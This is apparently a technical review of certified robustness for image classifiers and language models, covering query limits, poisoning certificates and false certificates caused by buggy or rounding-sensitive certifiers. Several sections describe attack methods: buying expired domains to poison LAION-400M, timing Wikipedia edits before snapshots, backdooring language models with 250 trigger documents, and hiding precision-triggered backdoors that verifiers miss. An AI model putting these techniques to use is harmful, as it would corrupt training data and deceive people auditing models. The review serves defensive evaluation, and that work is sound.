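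The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. When two attacks were compared on the same model, the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. A defence that looks best in a test with one attempt per input may therefore be a poor choice for a public service.

The estimate is based on independent attempts by a fixed attack, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from earlier attempts. It also depends most on the inputs with the smallest chances of success, and a short test gives the least information about those. Feng and colleagues give confidence intervals, but these depend on the beta distribution being right. The method is well suited to planning tests and comparing defences, but a security claim about ten times as many attempts as anyone has made needs more support.

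### What the claim has to count

The marketplace's claim about its firearm filter allowed ten attempts per photograph. To enforce that limit, the marketplace must recognise an altered copy as the same photograph, a problem that stateful defences only partly solve. A limit on all submissions from an account is easier to enforce, but it must be low. Chen and colleagues mention a commercial service that allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, or 2.6 million a day. At that rate, an attack with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt would have a 93 percent chance of succeeding within a day.

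The claim should therefore state a total number of attempts. Suppose attackers control 100 accounts, each account may submit ten pictures a day, and the model stays in use for a year. The attackers then have 365,000 attempts. To keep their chance of any success below 5 percent, the chance per attempt must be at most about 1 in 7 million. For false certificates, smoothing can meet this limit by using a smaller alpha, and the maximum radius with 100,000 copies is still 3.60σ. No comparable setting exists for changes larger than the radius. To show such a low success rate for those changes with 95 percent confidence, the operator would need about 21 million independent test attempts without a single success, and the result would hold only for the attacks tested.

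The hundred accounts may belong to one person or to a hundred people who share what they find. A limit per account treats both cases alike, so the claim needs a limit on the group's total queries and a reason to believe that limit will hold, such as the price of a verified account.

Query limits don't restrict what an attacker can learn from an offline copy of the model. A stateful defence can't detect a search on a stolen or imitated model, because the service receives no queries. If the operator can't show that the model will stay secret, the security claim should allow for unlimited offline attempts and count only submissions to the live service. The certificates still hold in that case, as long as the service draws fresh noise for each input.

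The model's lifetime matters because a patient attacker can wait for the service to delete old queries. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, an attack that would raise 97 alarms can avoid all of them by taking a little over a year. Replacing the model every six months would interrupt the attack, although some of what the attacker had learned would probably work on the new model. The operator also has to count false certificates across versions. Twelve monthly models, each with a 1 percent chance of issuing at least one false certificate, could have a combined chance of about 11 percent over the year.

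## Poisoned training data: from a certified number of samples to a claim about the pipeline

Query limits don't help against someone who poisons the training data before the model is deployed. A certificate against poisoning guarantees that a prediction stays the same only if the number of changed training samples is within a fixed budget, which for small photographs is often below ten. A claim about the whole training pipeline therefore needs a reason to believe that attackers stayed within that budget.

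### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method that much of the later work builds on.

1. Compute a hash of each training sample, which is a number that depends only on the sample itself. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by k and use the remainder to assign the sample to one of k partitions.
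3. Train a separate model on each partition.
4. To classify an input, run all k models and return the class with the most votes.

Adding or removing a sample changes only one partition, so it changes at most one model and one vote. For this to hold, the hash must depend only on the sample. If the program assigned samples to partitions in rotation instead, one insertion near the top of the list would shift all later samples into different partitions and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable so that an unchanged partition always produces the same model. To ensure this, Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each partition and fix the random seeds.

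In the worst case, each changed vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the budget is therefore

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down

If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead counts as one vote smaller.

Suppose the marketplace trains its firearm filter on 50,000 photographs, divided among 250 models. For one upload, 160 models vote "firearm", 61 vote "kitchen tool" and 29 vote for other classes. The lead is 99 votes, so the budget is 49 samples, or about 0.1 percent of the training set. After 49 changes, the vote is at worst 111 to 110 and "firearm" still wins, but a fiftieth change could make it 110 to 111.

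The 49 changes are insertions and deletions. Altering a photograph counts as two changes, because it removes the original and inserts a new version, which may hash to a different partition. The same certificate therefore covers only 24 altered photographs.

The certificate doesn't require a clean training set. If attackers have already inserted 49 photographs, the clean set differs from the one in use by 49 samples, so models trained on the clean set would have given this upload the same answer. The run-time check for altered inputs relies on the same symmetry. The certificate also covers an upload that carries a backdoor trigger, as long as the service counts the votes on that upload, because votes on ordinary test photographs don't show how the models will vote when the trigger appears.

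### Budgets and accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, on small photographs and on a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Images | Training samples | Models | Median budget | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
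| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

At the median budget, half of the test images are classified correctly and certified. The largest possible budget is half the number of models, but adding models leaves less training data for each. On MNIST this hardly matters, since 3,000 models that are wrong half the time still produce an accurate vote. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowers the accuracy and the median budget. With 1,000 models, accuracy falls to 44.52 percent, which is below half, so there is no median budget.

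The upload with a budget of 49 is an unusually good case. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that with 250 models, only 13.55 percent of CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly with a certificate against 50 changes.

The accuracy loss comes mainly from the shortage of data. Levine and Feizi also tried a version that assumes attackers can change labels but not images. All the models can then learn general visual features from the whole collection, and only the labels need partitioning. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version had 89.02 percent accuracy and a median budget of 392 changed labels. It would suit an operator that takes its own photographs and hires others to label them, but not one that collects pictures from the web.

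Wang and colleagues certify robustness to somewhat more poisoned samples by letting the training sets overlap. Their method, Finite Aggregation, splits the data into k × d small partitions and gives each partition to d of k × d models. Each model still sees 1/k of the data, and a poisoned sample still reaches 1/k of the models. But the certifier can now check how the models reached by a given sample vote. If some of them already vote for the runner-up, the attacker gains nothing by controlling them, so the certifier can subtract less from the lead.

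Using 1,600 models instead of 50 raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against ten changes from 46.44 to 50.31 percent. The largest gains were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. Accuracy barely fell, but a gain of about four points is small for training 32 times as many models.

Other methods draw the training subsets at random, which gives their certificates a failure probability. Wang and colleagues point out that these failure probabilities add up over the life of a service, as they do in randomized smoothing. Fixed partitions give an exact count and don't have this problem.

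### Guarantees for one prediction and for many

Each of these certificates covers one prediction. Levine and Feizi compute certified accuracy as if the attacker could use the full budget against each test image separately, but a real attacker has to use one poisoned training set against all of them. Wang and colleagues give the example of two test images where the attacker can change either prediction but not both. Neither image has a certificate, but at least one prediction will stay correct, so accuracy under attack is at least 50 percent.

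A collective certificate guarantees this kind of total. For a single inserted or deleted training sample on CIFAR-10 with 50 models, Wang and colleagues computed a guaranteed accuracy of 68.79 percent with a collective certificate and 67.85 percent with separate certificates.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger difference for classifiers that learn a new task from a few labelled examples per class. Its classifier uses a pretrained model such as CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. For each class, the classifier measures the distance from a new picture to every example, discards the M largest and M smallest distances, and adds up the rest, along with a term based on the picture's distance to the class name. It then picks the class with the lowest total.

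Discarding the extremes limits the effect of a few poisoned examples. If attackers alter at most M examples of a class, that class's total stays within a range that the certifier can calculate from the original distances. A prediction gets a certificate if the winning class's highest possible total is below every other class's lowest possible total, however the attacker divides the altered examples among the classes. For the collective certificate, the program tries each division, counts the test pictures that lose their certificate, and keeps the highest count.

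The collective method had a certified accuracy of 94 percent on a dataset of small photographs with four altered examples, while an earlier method that certifies each prediction separately had 37 percent. Not all of this gain comes from counting collectively, because the earlier method also ignores the class names.

The right kind of certificate depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to ruin the firearm filter has to change many predictions, and a collective certificate limits how many can change. But one selling a particular pistol can use all the poisoned samples to get a single photograph past the filter. A collective certificate covering 94 percent of predictions is little help against that attack, because it doesn't identify which photographs are in the other 6 percent.

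Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, also bound the loss of accuracy over a whole test set. They assume that attackers can change any number of training images, but each only by a limited amount. They train models on many poisoned datasets, label each result safe or unsafe by its loss of accuracy, and train another network to separate the two groups. A statistical bound then limits the chance that a new training run breaks the conditions for safety. This bound relies on a sample of training runs, and an attacker has no reason to produce a typical one. The bound is therefore probably weaker against an attacker than one that covers every possible change.

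### Budgets that differ between inputs

Poisoning budgets vary between inputs as much as certified radii do. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, and attackers who change only labels. They looked for the smallest number of label changes that would let such a classifier fit all the training labels, including the changed ones, and assign a chosen input to the attacker's class.

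They proved that finding this number is NP-complete, so their tool computes bounds instead. For the lower bound, it splits the training set into parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the answers. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label, trains a classifier, and counts the original labels that this classifier gets wrong.

On Census Income, a dataset with 80,136 training records, the median lower bound was 0 and the average was 87. Only 15 percent of test inputs had a lower bound above 0, but 5 percent had one above 500, so an operator can infer little about any particular input from the average. An input with a lower bound of 0 may still be hard to attack, because a bound of 0 means only that the tool could prove nothing. The average upper bound was 2,542 labels. Some inputs are fragile, though. In a collection of handwritten digits, the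 tool found a 0 that the model would classify as a 4 if just two training labels were changed.

Even the lower bounds above 500 may overstate the attacker's task. The definition requires a classifier that fits every altered label, but ordinary training tolerates some errors. When no flat boundary separates the data, the count includes some labels the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

### Separate limits on samples, features, labels and inputs

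Partition certificates assume that one bad sample gives the attacker complete control of a model. This is too pessimistic if the attacker can make only small changes to each image. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, therefore set four limits:

- the number of training samples that the attacker can alter;
- the size of the change to each altered sample's features, such as its pixels;
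- the change to its label;
- the size of the change to the input that the finished model receives.

Each model trains on a small random sample of the data, with noise added to the features and sometimes to the labels. The models then vote on the input, which also has noise added. The sampling leaves most poisoned images out of each model's training data, and the noise hides small changes in the rest.

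For example, suppose the attacker alters 600 of 60,000 images, each model trains on 100 random images, and the noise has σ = 0.5. A model's sample then contains one altered image on average, and 37 percent of samples contain none. Under the simplest of the paper's bounds, the attacker can shift at most the following share of the vote.

| Largest l2 change to each altered image | Largest share of votes shifted |
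|---|---|
| unlimited | 63% |
| 2.0 | 62% |
| 1.0 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 29% |

A certificate requires a lead of more than twice this share. At a limit of 0.5, a vote of 80 to 20 percent is enough. At 1.0, the winner needs about 98 percent of the votes, and at 2.0 no lead is large enough. Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST show a similar pattern, with certificates hardly better than those for unlimited changes once the limit reached 2.

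The four limits also interact. If the attacker in this example can change the input by 0.5 as well as each altered training image, the share rises from 29 to just over 50 percent and the certificate no longer holds. An operator therefore can't combine the largest certified value of each limit from separate tests into a single claim. Rose and Oprea recommend reporting the whole region of combinations the certificate covers.

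On the task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, with limits of 1 on both training images and inputs, their method kept a certified accuracy of over 45 percent with 2 percent of the training set poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling had no certified accuracy beyond 0.5 percent poisoning. Adding noise to the labels improved the results only when there were two classes. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

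The framework covers replaced samples but not insertions or deletions. It therefore suits a fixed list of items whose contents may change, but not a service that accepts new uploads, because an attacker can send more of them. The limit on feature changes needs its own justification. Someone who controls a web page can replace the whole picture, so a limit of 0.5 is realistic only if another safeguard compares each picture with a trusted original.

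### How many samples an attacker can reach

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured what it costs to control part of a large dataset. LAION-400M is a list of about 408 million image addresses with captions. It doesn't include the images, so users download them later. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one can serve any picture from its old addresses.

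In 2023, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could get at least 0.05 percent, or about 200,000. The buyer can't change the captions or add new addresses, but replacing images is enough for an attack. When researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, the model misclassified a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. With a different set of 1,000 images, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90 percent of the time.

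Researchers bought a few of the expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

Wikipedia is also vulnerable, because many training sets use snapshots of the site, which copy each article at a predictable time. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Volunteers usually revert malicious edits within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the edited version.

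Poisoning a language model takes an even smaller fraction of its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

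The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, not on their share of the data.

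Gibberish is fairly harmless, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. The study also doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor models much larger than 13 billion parameters. But it removes the main reason to think that larger datasets offer protection by diluting the poison.

### Why a percentage can mislead

The upload with a budget of 49 tolerates changes to 49 training samples, or about 0.1 percent of the training set. $60 buys about 40,000 samples of LAION-400M, which is far more than 49 but only 0.01 percent of that dataset. The certificate therefore seems to leave a wide safety margin if we compare percentages instead of sample counts.

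The percentage doesn't carry over because a partition certificate's budget depends on the number of models, not the size of the dataset. With 250 models, the budget can't exceed 125, whether they train on 50,000 images or 408 million. To tolerate 40,000 replaced images, which count as 80,000 changes, an operator would need at least 160,000 models that all agreed, each trained on about 2,500 images.

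Percentages also make attackers look weaker than they are. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a claim that less than 0.001 percent of the training text is malicious would still allow about 1,500 poisoned documents, six times as many as the attack needed. A budget should therefore include the number of samples as well as the size of the dataset.

### Certificates for language models

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certified the tool calls of a one-billion-parameter language model. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of the model and fine-tuned each copy on its own 100. The median certified budget was 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5 percent of the training set, and the maximum possible was 250. The copies therefore voted almost unanimously on at least half of the test cases.

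This budget is for an attacker who wants a particular wrong output, which usually takes more changes than causing any wrong output. If the attacker of the firearm filter wants a class that got only 10 of the 250 votes, rather than the runner-up with 61, the attacker has to move 75 votes from "firearm" to that class to reach a tie at 85 each. The budget against this attack is therefore 74 instead of 49.

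The vote chose the right tool in 67 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning, so the method did benefit from its training data. Even with no attacker, about one call in three was still wrong. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per call, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

Longer answers are harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models on data about which answers people prefer. The part of the answer guaranteed to stay the same averaged about six tokens with one changed sample and half a token or less with nine.

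They also report collective certificates against harmful answers. For one of the models, these raised the share of prompts protected against a harmful first token from 26 to 95.5 percent, with nine changed samples. These figures need checking because the formula, as printed, lets the attacker act only on copies that already vote for the harmful token, which don't need to be changed.

The median budget of 249 is close to the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues only by coincidence. The certificate covers the fine-tuning examples, while those documents were in the pretraining data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could change every vote at once.

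Partitioning the pretraining data would be far less practical. To guarantee tolerance of 250 inserted documents, an operator would need at least 501 models, even if the models always agreed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so each of the 501 models would get about 520 million tokens. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for only 26 million parameters. None of the certificates described here covers pretraining data at this scale, and plain partitioning is unlikely to produce a useful one.

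Partitioning may protect much better in practice than the certificate guarantees. The proof assumes that one bad document is enough to corrupt a model, but Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few. If each of the 501 small models also took 250 documents to corrupt, an attacker would need about 63,000 to control a majority. That is only a guess, because Souly and colleagues did not test models this small. Ghitu and Wicker have more direct evidence. An attack that poisoned 10 percent of the preference data succeeded 48.9 percent of the time against a single model and 5.7 percent against 20 voting copies, although 10 percent is far more poisoning than they could certify against.

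### What counts as one sample

Certificates are stated in numbers of samples, but one attacker may control many samples through a domain, an account or a job as a labeller. The operator can instead certify a number of sources by hashing the source of each sample rather than its content. All samples from one source then go to the same partition, so the same proof applies to sources.

LAION-400M's images came from about 5.6 million domains. If a domain costs $10 a year, an attacker with $60 can buy six and change at most six votes, however many images those domains host. A prediction with a lead of 99 votes would then withstand the purchase of 49 domains, so an attacker would have to spend about $500 to change it. An operator can compare that amount with what the attacker stands to gain, as with the phishing detectors. However, the partitions would be uneven because some domains host far more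 images than others, and the vote might be less accurate.

Labelling has the same problem. If 100 people each label 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, one dishonest labeller can exceed the median budget of 392 labels. Sending all of a person's labels to the same partition would limit that person to influencing one vote.

Exact copies of a sample do little harm, because they have the same hash and end up in the same partition. An attacker can spread the copies across partitions by changing one pixel in each. Removing near-duplicates before partitioning to prevent this can invalidate the certificate. If an inserted image causes the program to delete a genuine one from another partition, a single insertion has changed two models.

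Any step that uses the whole dataset carries a similar risk. Levine and Feizi started from code that scaled the pixels in each partition with constants computed from the full training set. They switched to separate constants for each partition because one inserted image could otherwise have slightly changed every model. An operator has to check for the same problem in filters, vocabularies built from the training text, and settings tuned on the complete data.

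Pretrained components are the largest gap of this kind. The certificates of Lai and colleagues cover the few labelled examples but not the pretrained model that turns images into numbers. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images to poison a model of the same type as CLIP in a test attack. The operator therefore needs separate evidence about how the supplier trained the component, or must state in the claim that it trusts the supplier.

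### Records of where the data came from

Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every file. An attacker can't make a different file with the same hash, as they could with the sum of pixel values that assigns images to partitions. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then reject pictures that have changed since the maintainers collected them. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks, but three large datasets released later did not provide the hashes.

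The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M differed from the originals, and the researchers found no malicious ones among those they examined. Rejecting every changed file would have removed at least 45 percent of the dataset.

A matching hash shows that a file is the one the maintainers saw, but not that it was clean when they saw it. Collecting COYO-700M, another list of image addresses, took nearly a year. On the day it was released, an attacker could already have spent less than $1,000 to buy expired domains hosting 0.1 percent of its images.

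Suppose the marketplace retrains the filter every month on user-uploaded photographs and accepts at most five from each account. A budget of 49 then covers nine dishonest accounts but not ten. If the marketplace keeps old photographs in the training set and the limit of five applies per month, one account can contribute 60 in a year and exceed the budget alone. The limit therefore has to apply to each account's total in the current training set. To show that it held, the operator needs a record of which account supplied each photograph and who labelled it, and evidence that ten accounts don't belong to the same person.

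## Certification programs that issued false certificates

The marketplace's certificates also depend on the program that computes them. The theorems behind certificates assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but a service runs code that rounds its results and may contain mistakes. Tobler and colleagues found a mistake in the software that Leino and colleagues published with their Lipschitz networks. If an input gave every class the same score, the software certified the answer at every radius. Such an input normally lies on a class boundary, where the correct radius is zero.

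### The equal-scores error

To certify a radius ε, the software works out the highest score that each rival class i could reach against the winning class j:

yᵢ + ε × Lᵢⱼ

Here yᵢ is the rival class's score, and Lᵢⱼ is the Lipschitz bound on how fast the gap between the two classes' scores can change. The largest of these values becomes the score of the extra class, "not certified", and the network outputs that class if its score exceeds the highest score among the original classes.

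This comparison must exclude the winning class. The code identified the winner by its score, so it excluded every class with the top score. When all the scores were equal, no classes remained to compare, so the extra class got a score of minus infinity and the answer passed at any ε.

Exact ties are rare in ordinary images, but an attacker who knows the weights can search for one by adjusting an input until all its scores are zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

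### Lipschitz constants that were too small

The same software used power iteration to estimate the most that each layer can stretch a vector. This method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the layer's matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats both steps. The vector turns toward the direction of greatest stretch. Since no vector stretches by more than the maximum, the estimate approaches the true value from below, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound.

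A bug made the error much larger. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a billionth to the vector's length before each rescaling. In a layer with very small weights, the vector can be shorter than a billionth, so every rescaling shrinks it and the estimate falls far below the true value.

Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary MNIST network. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which left the network's answers unchanged. The software then reported that 98.42 percent of test digits were correctly classified and certified at an l2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 digits. Someone could publish such a network as robust, and a buyer who checked it with the published software would get the same false result.

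### A certifier proved correct

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. They proved that if the program certifies an output at ε, then every input within ε of any input that produces that output gets the same class. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no uncontrolled rounding errors of its own.

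It replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches a layer's largest stretch from above. The estimate uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the matrix's largest stretch. Each round multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which squares every stretch and makes the largest one dominate the sum. A final root undoes the squaring. For a layer that stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, the estimate is 2.24 at first, 2.03 after one round and 2.001 after two.

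The proof takes a few standard facts about vectors and matrices as axioms, and users also have to trust Dafny. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add to each neuron. It also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers.

Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds. The new program certified 95.74 percent of MNIST test digits at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76 percent for the old one. The bugs had almost no effect on a normally trained network, so ordinary test results would not have revealed them.

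### Rounding in the network

Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so if you add 0.03 to one million, the result is still one million.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether such errors could make the Dafny certifier issue false certificates. On normally trained networks, the false certificates found had radii of at most about two millionths. A search at the usual radii found no false certificates for test images.

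Murray got a different result after altering the weights. The altered MNIST network adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors that can exceed the gaps between scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 digits at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within 0.3 of the digit that the network classified differently. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9 percent of those issued. The search may have missed other false certificates on both networks.

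A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can move a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's repaired check therefore adds a separate term:

margin > L × ε + E

E bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at every point in the ball, including the input. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment gives a tighter value of E. The table shows the share of test images that were classified correctly and certified.

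| Network | l2 radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images have many pixel values and the radius is small by comparison. The loss is still much smaller than with ERAN, an earlier verifier that also accounts for rounding. ERAN's 32-bit mode verified 0.02 percent of images on the same network. Murray's check certified nothing with 16-bit numbers.

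The new method also computes the CIFAR-10 network's Lipschitz bounds in 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its errors. Murray checked the mathematics in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program, so it could still contain a bug like the equal-scores error.

### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, broke smoothing with a classifier that fits on one line. It looks at a single pixel value x and answers "1" if the computer finds that

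(x − a) + a = x, where a = 210/255

This is always true in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it depends on the last digits of *x*. Almost all noisy copies of *a* pass the test, but only 46 percent of noisy copies of 0 do. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "1" at *a* and "0" at 0, which is 0.82 away from *a*. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around *a*, which is false because that radius includes 0.

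The proof behind smoothing relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. Rounding weakens this overlap because the last digits of a noisy value contain traces of the original value. These traces are faint in a single pixel but add up over an image's thousands of values. Voráček and Hein estimate that a CIFAR-10 image can have a neighbour, differing by at most 2/255 per value, that could have produced only about 1 in 5 million of the image's noisy copies. The votes for one image then give almost no information about the other.

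Voráček and Hein built a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could hide such a classifier in a product to pass an official test on known images. They compare this to car makers' use of software that detected emissions tests.

Their repair rounds every noisy value to a whole grey level, which removes the traces. The program draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and precisely calculated probabilities, instead of adding floating-point noise to the image. Certified accuracy barely changes for ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, it was 50.2 percent at radius 0.5 with or without the repair. The one-line classifier's radius drops to 0.6, which is correct.

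On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies per photograph, the repaired method took 8.67 seconds per photograph and the standard one took 8.65. These times were measured with one set of noise for the whole test set. With new noise for every photograph, the repaired method took 129 seconds. A public service needs new noise for each input, so it would need about 15 times as much computing time unless someone writes a faster sampler.

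Researchers disagree about whether rounding has broken the certificates of an ordinary smoothed classifier. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein reported such attacks in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. The two suspect the reported successes were unlucky samples, because the attack seems to have relied on a single majority vote without a confidence bound. This is a good reason to doubt the successes, but it doesn't prove the attack fails. Murray accepts the attack paper's more general finding that rounding in a certifier can inflate its radii. An operator doesn't need to settle the dispute, because the one-line classifier already shows the standard procedure is unsound.

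### Faulty random numbers

Smoothing also assumes that the noise is Gaussian with the stated σ. Suppose a flat class boundary lies 0.5 from an image. With σ = 0.5, the image's class gets 84 percent of the votes, and the certified radius is correctly 0.5. If a faulty generator produces noise with half that spread, the class gets 97.7 percent of the votes, and the program certifies a radius of 1.0.

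Most programs get their noise from a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates a random-looking sequence from a seed. Another routine then converts the sequence to Gaussian values. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with a generator by changing one bit in every 64. This change caused robustness to be misstated by a factor of up to 81. The generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, at their default settings. An operator should therefore also test the Gaussian values that the classifier receives.

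The attacker has to control part of the operator's software, which is a strong but not absurd assumption. Dahiya and colleagues recall that the US National Security Agency got a backdoored random number generator into an official standard.

Even perfectly Gaussian noise can be unsafe for a public service if attackers can predict it. The default generators in NumPy and PyTorch are deterministic, so anyone who learns a generator's internal state can calculate its later output. A service under attack should use a cryptographic generator, which is designed to be unpredictable.

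### Votes that the certificate should have counted

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, September 2026) recertified a CIFAR-10 classifier released with a method called AuditVotes. The method keeps only the noisy copies of an input that the network classifies with confidence above 0.9, then takes a vote among them.

The smoothing formula requires the probability of a fixed outcome for a random noisy copy, in this case that the copy passes the filter and gets class A. The released code instead divided A's votes by the number of copies that passed the filter. The formula doesn't cover this ratio, because the fraction of copies that pass can change when the image is perturbed.

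Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 copies survive, and 4,500 of them vote for A and 500 for B. With σ = 0.25, and leaving aside sampling error, the code uses a share of 90 percent and gets a radius of 0.32. The correct probabilities are 45 and 5 percent, which give

R = (0.25/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)) = 0.19

The correction doesn't require running the network again. According to Khilji and colleagues, the AuditVotes theorem also used shares among surviving copies, while its proof used the joint probabilities. A reader could have found the error by comparing the theorem with its proof.

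They then certified the full test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of similar images. The table shows certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released formula | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Corrected formula | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| Same network without the filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

On CIFAR-10, the filter seemed to raise certified accuracy by 21 points but actually lowered it by 7.

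An invalid formula can still give a correct radius, so the researchers also looked for actual failures. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10.1 images, chosen by a rule that ignored the network's answers. For 12 of them, they found an altered image inside the released formula's radius that got a different label. They confirmed each case with 250,000 new noisy copies of both images. Sampling error can't explain this many failures, since an alpha of 0.001 allows for only about 0.13 false certificates among 128.

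The audit covers one image classifier, not the separate certificates AuditVotes provides for graph data. For another classifier in the same paper, recalculating the radii with arithmetic that bounds every rounding error did not change the number of certified images. In these experiments, using the wrong probability mattered far more than rounding in the radius calculation.

### Verifiers and deployment hardware

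Floating-point results also depend on precision and on the order of operations. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated from left to right, is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid sums like this in an MNIST network to switch its behaviour. One version was 98.11 percent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent accurate in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, was 0.11 percent accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 percent accurate when it processed ten at once.

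They tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, programs that try to prove robustness by analysing the network. All ten missed both the backdoor triggered by precision and one triggered by a rare order of additions. None of the hardware and software combinations in the study used that order.

These are worst cases, because the attacker supplies the network. Murray's search suggests that rounding rarely matters for normally trained networks at the usual radii. But an operator who downloads a network from a stranger can't assume it was trained normally.

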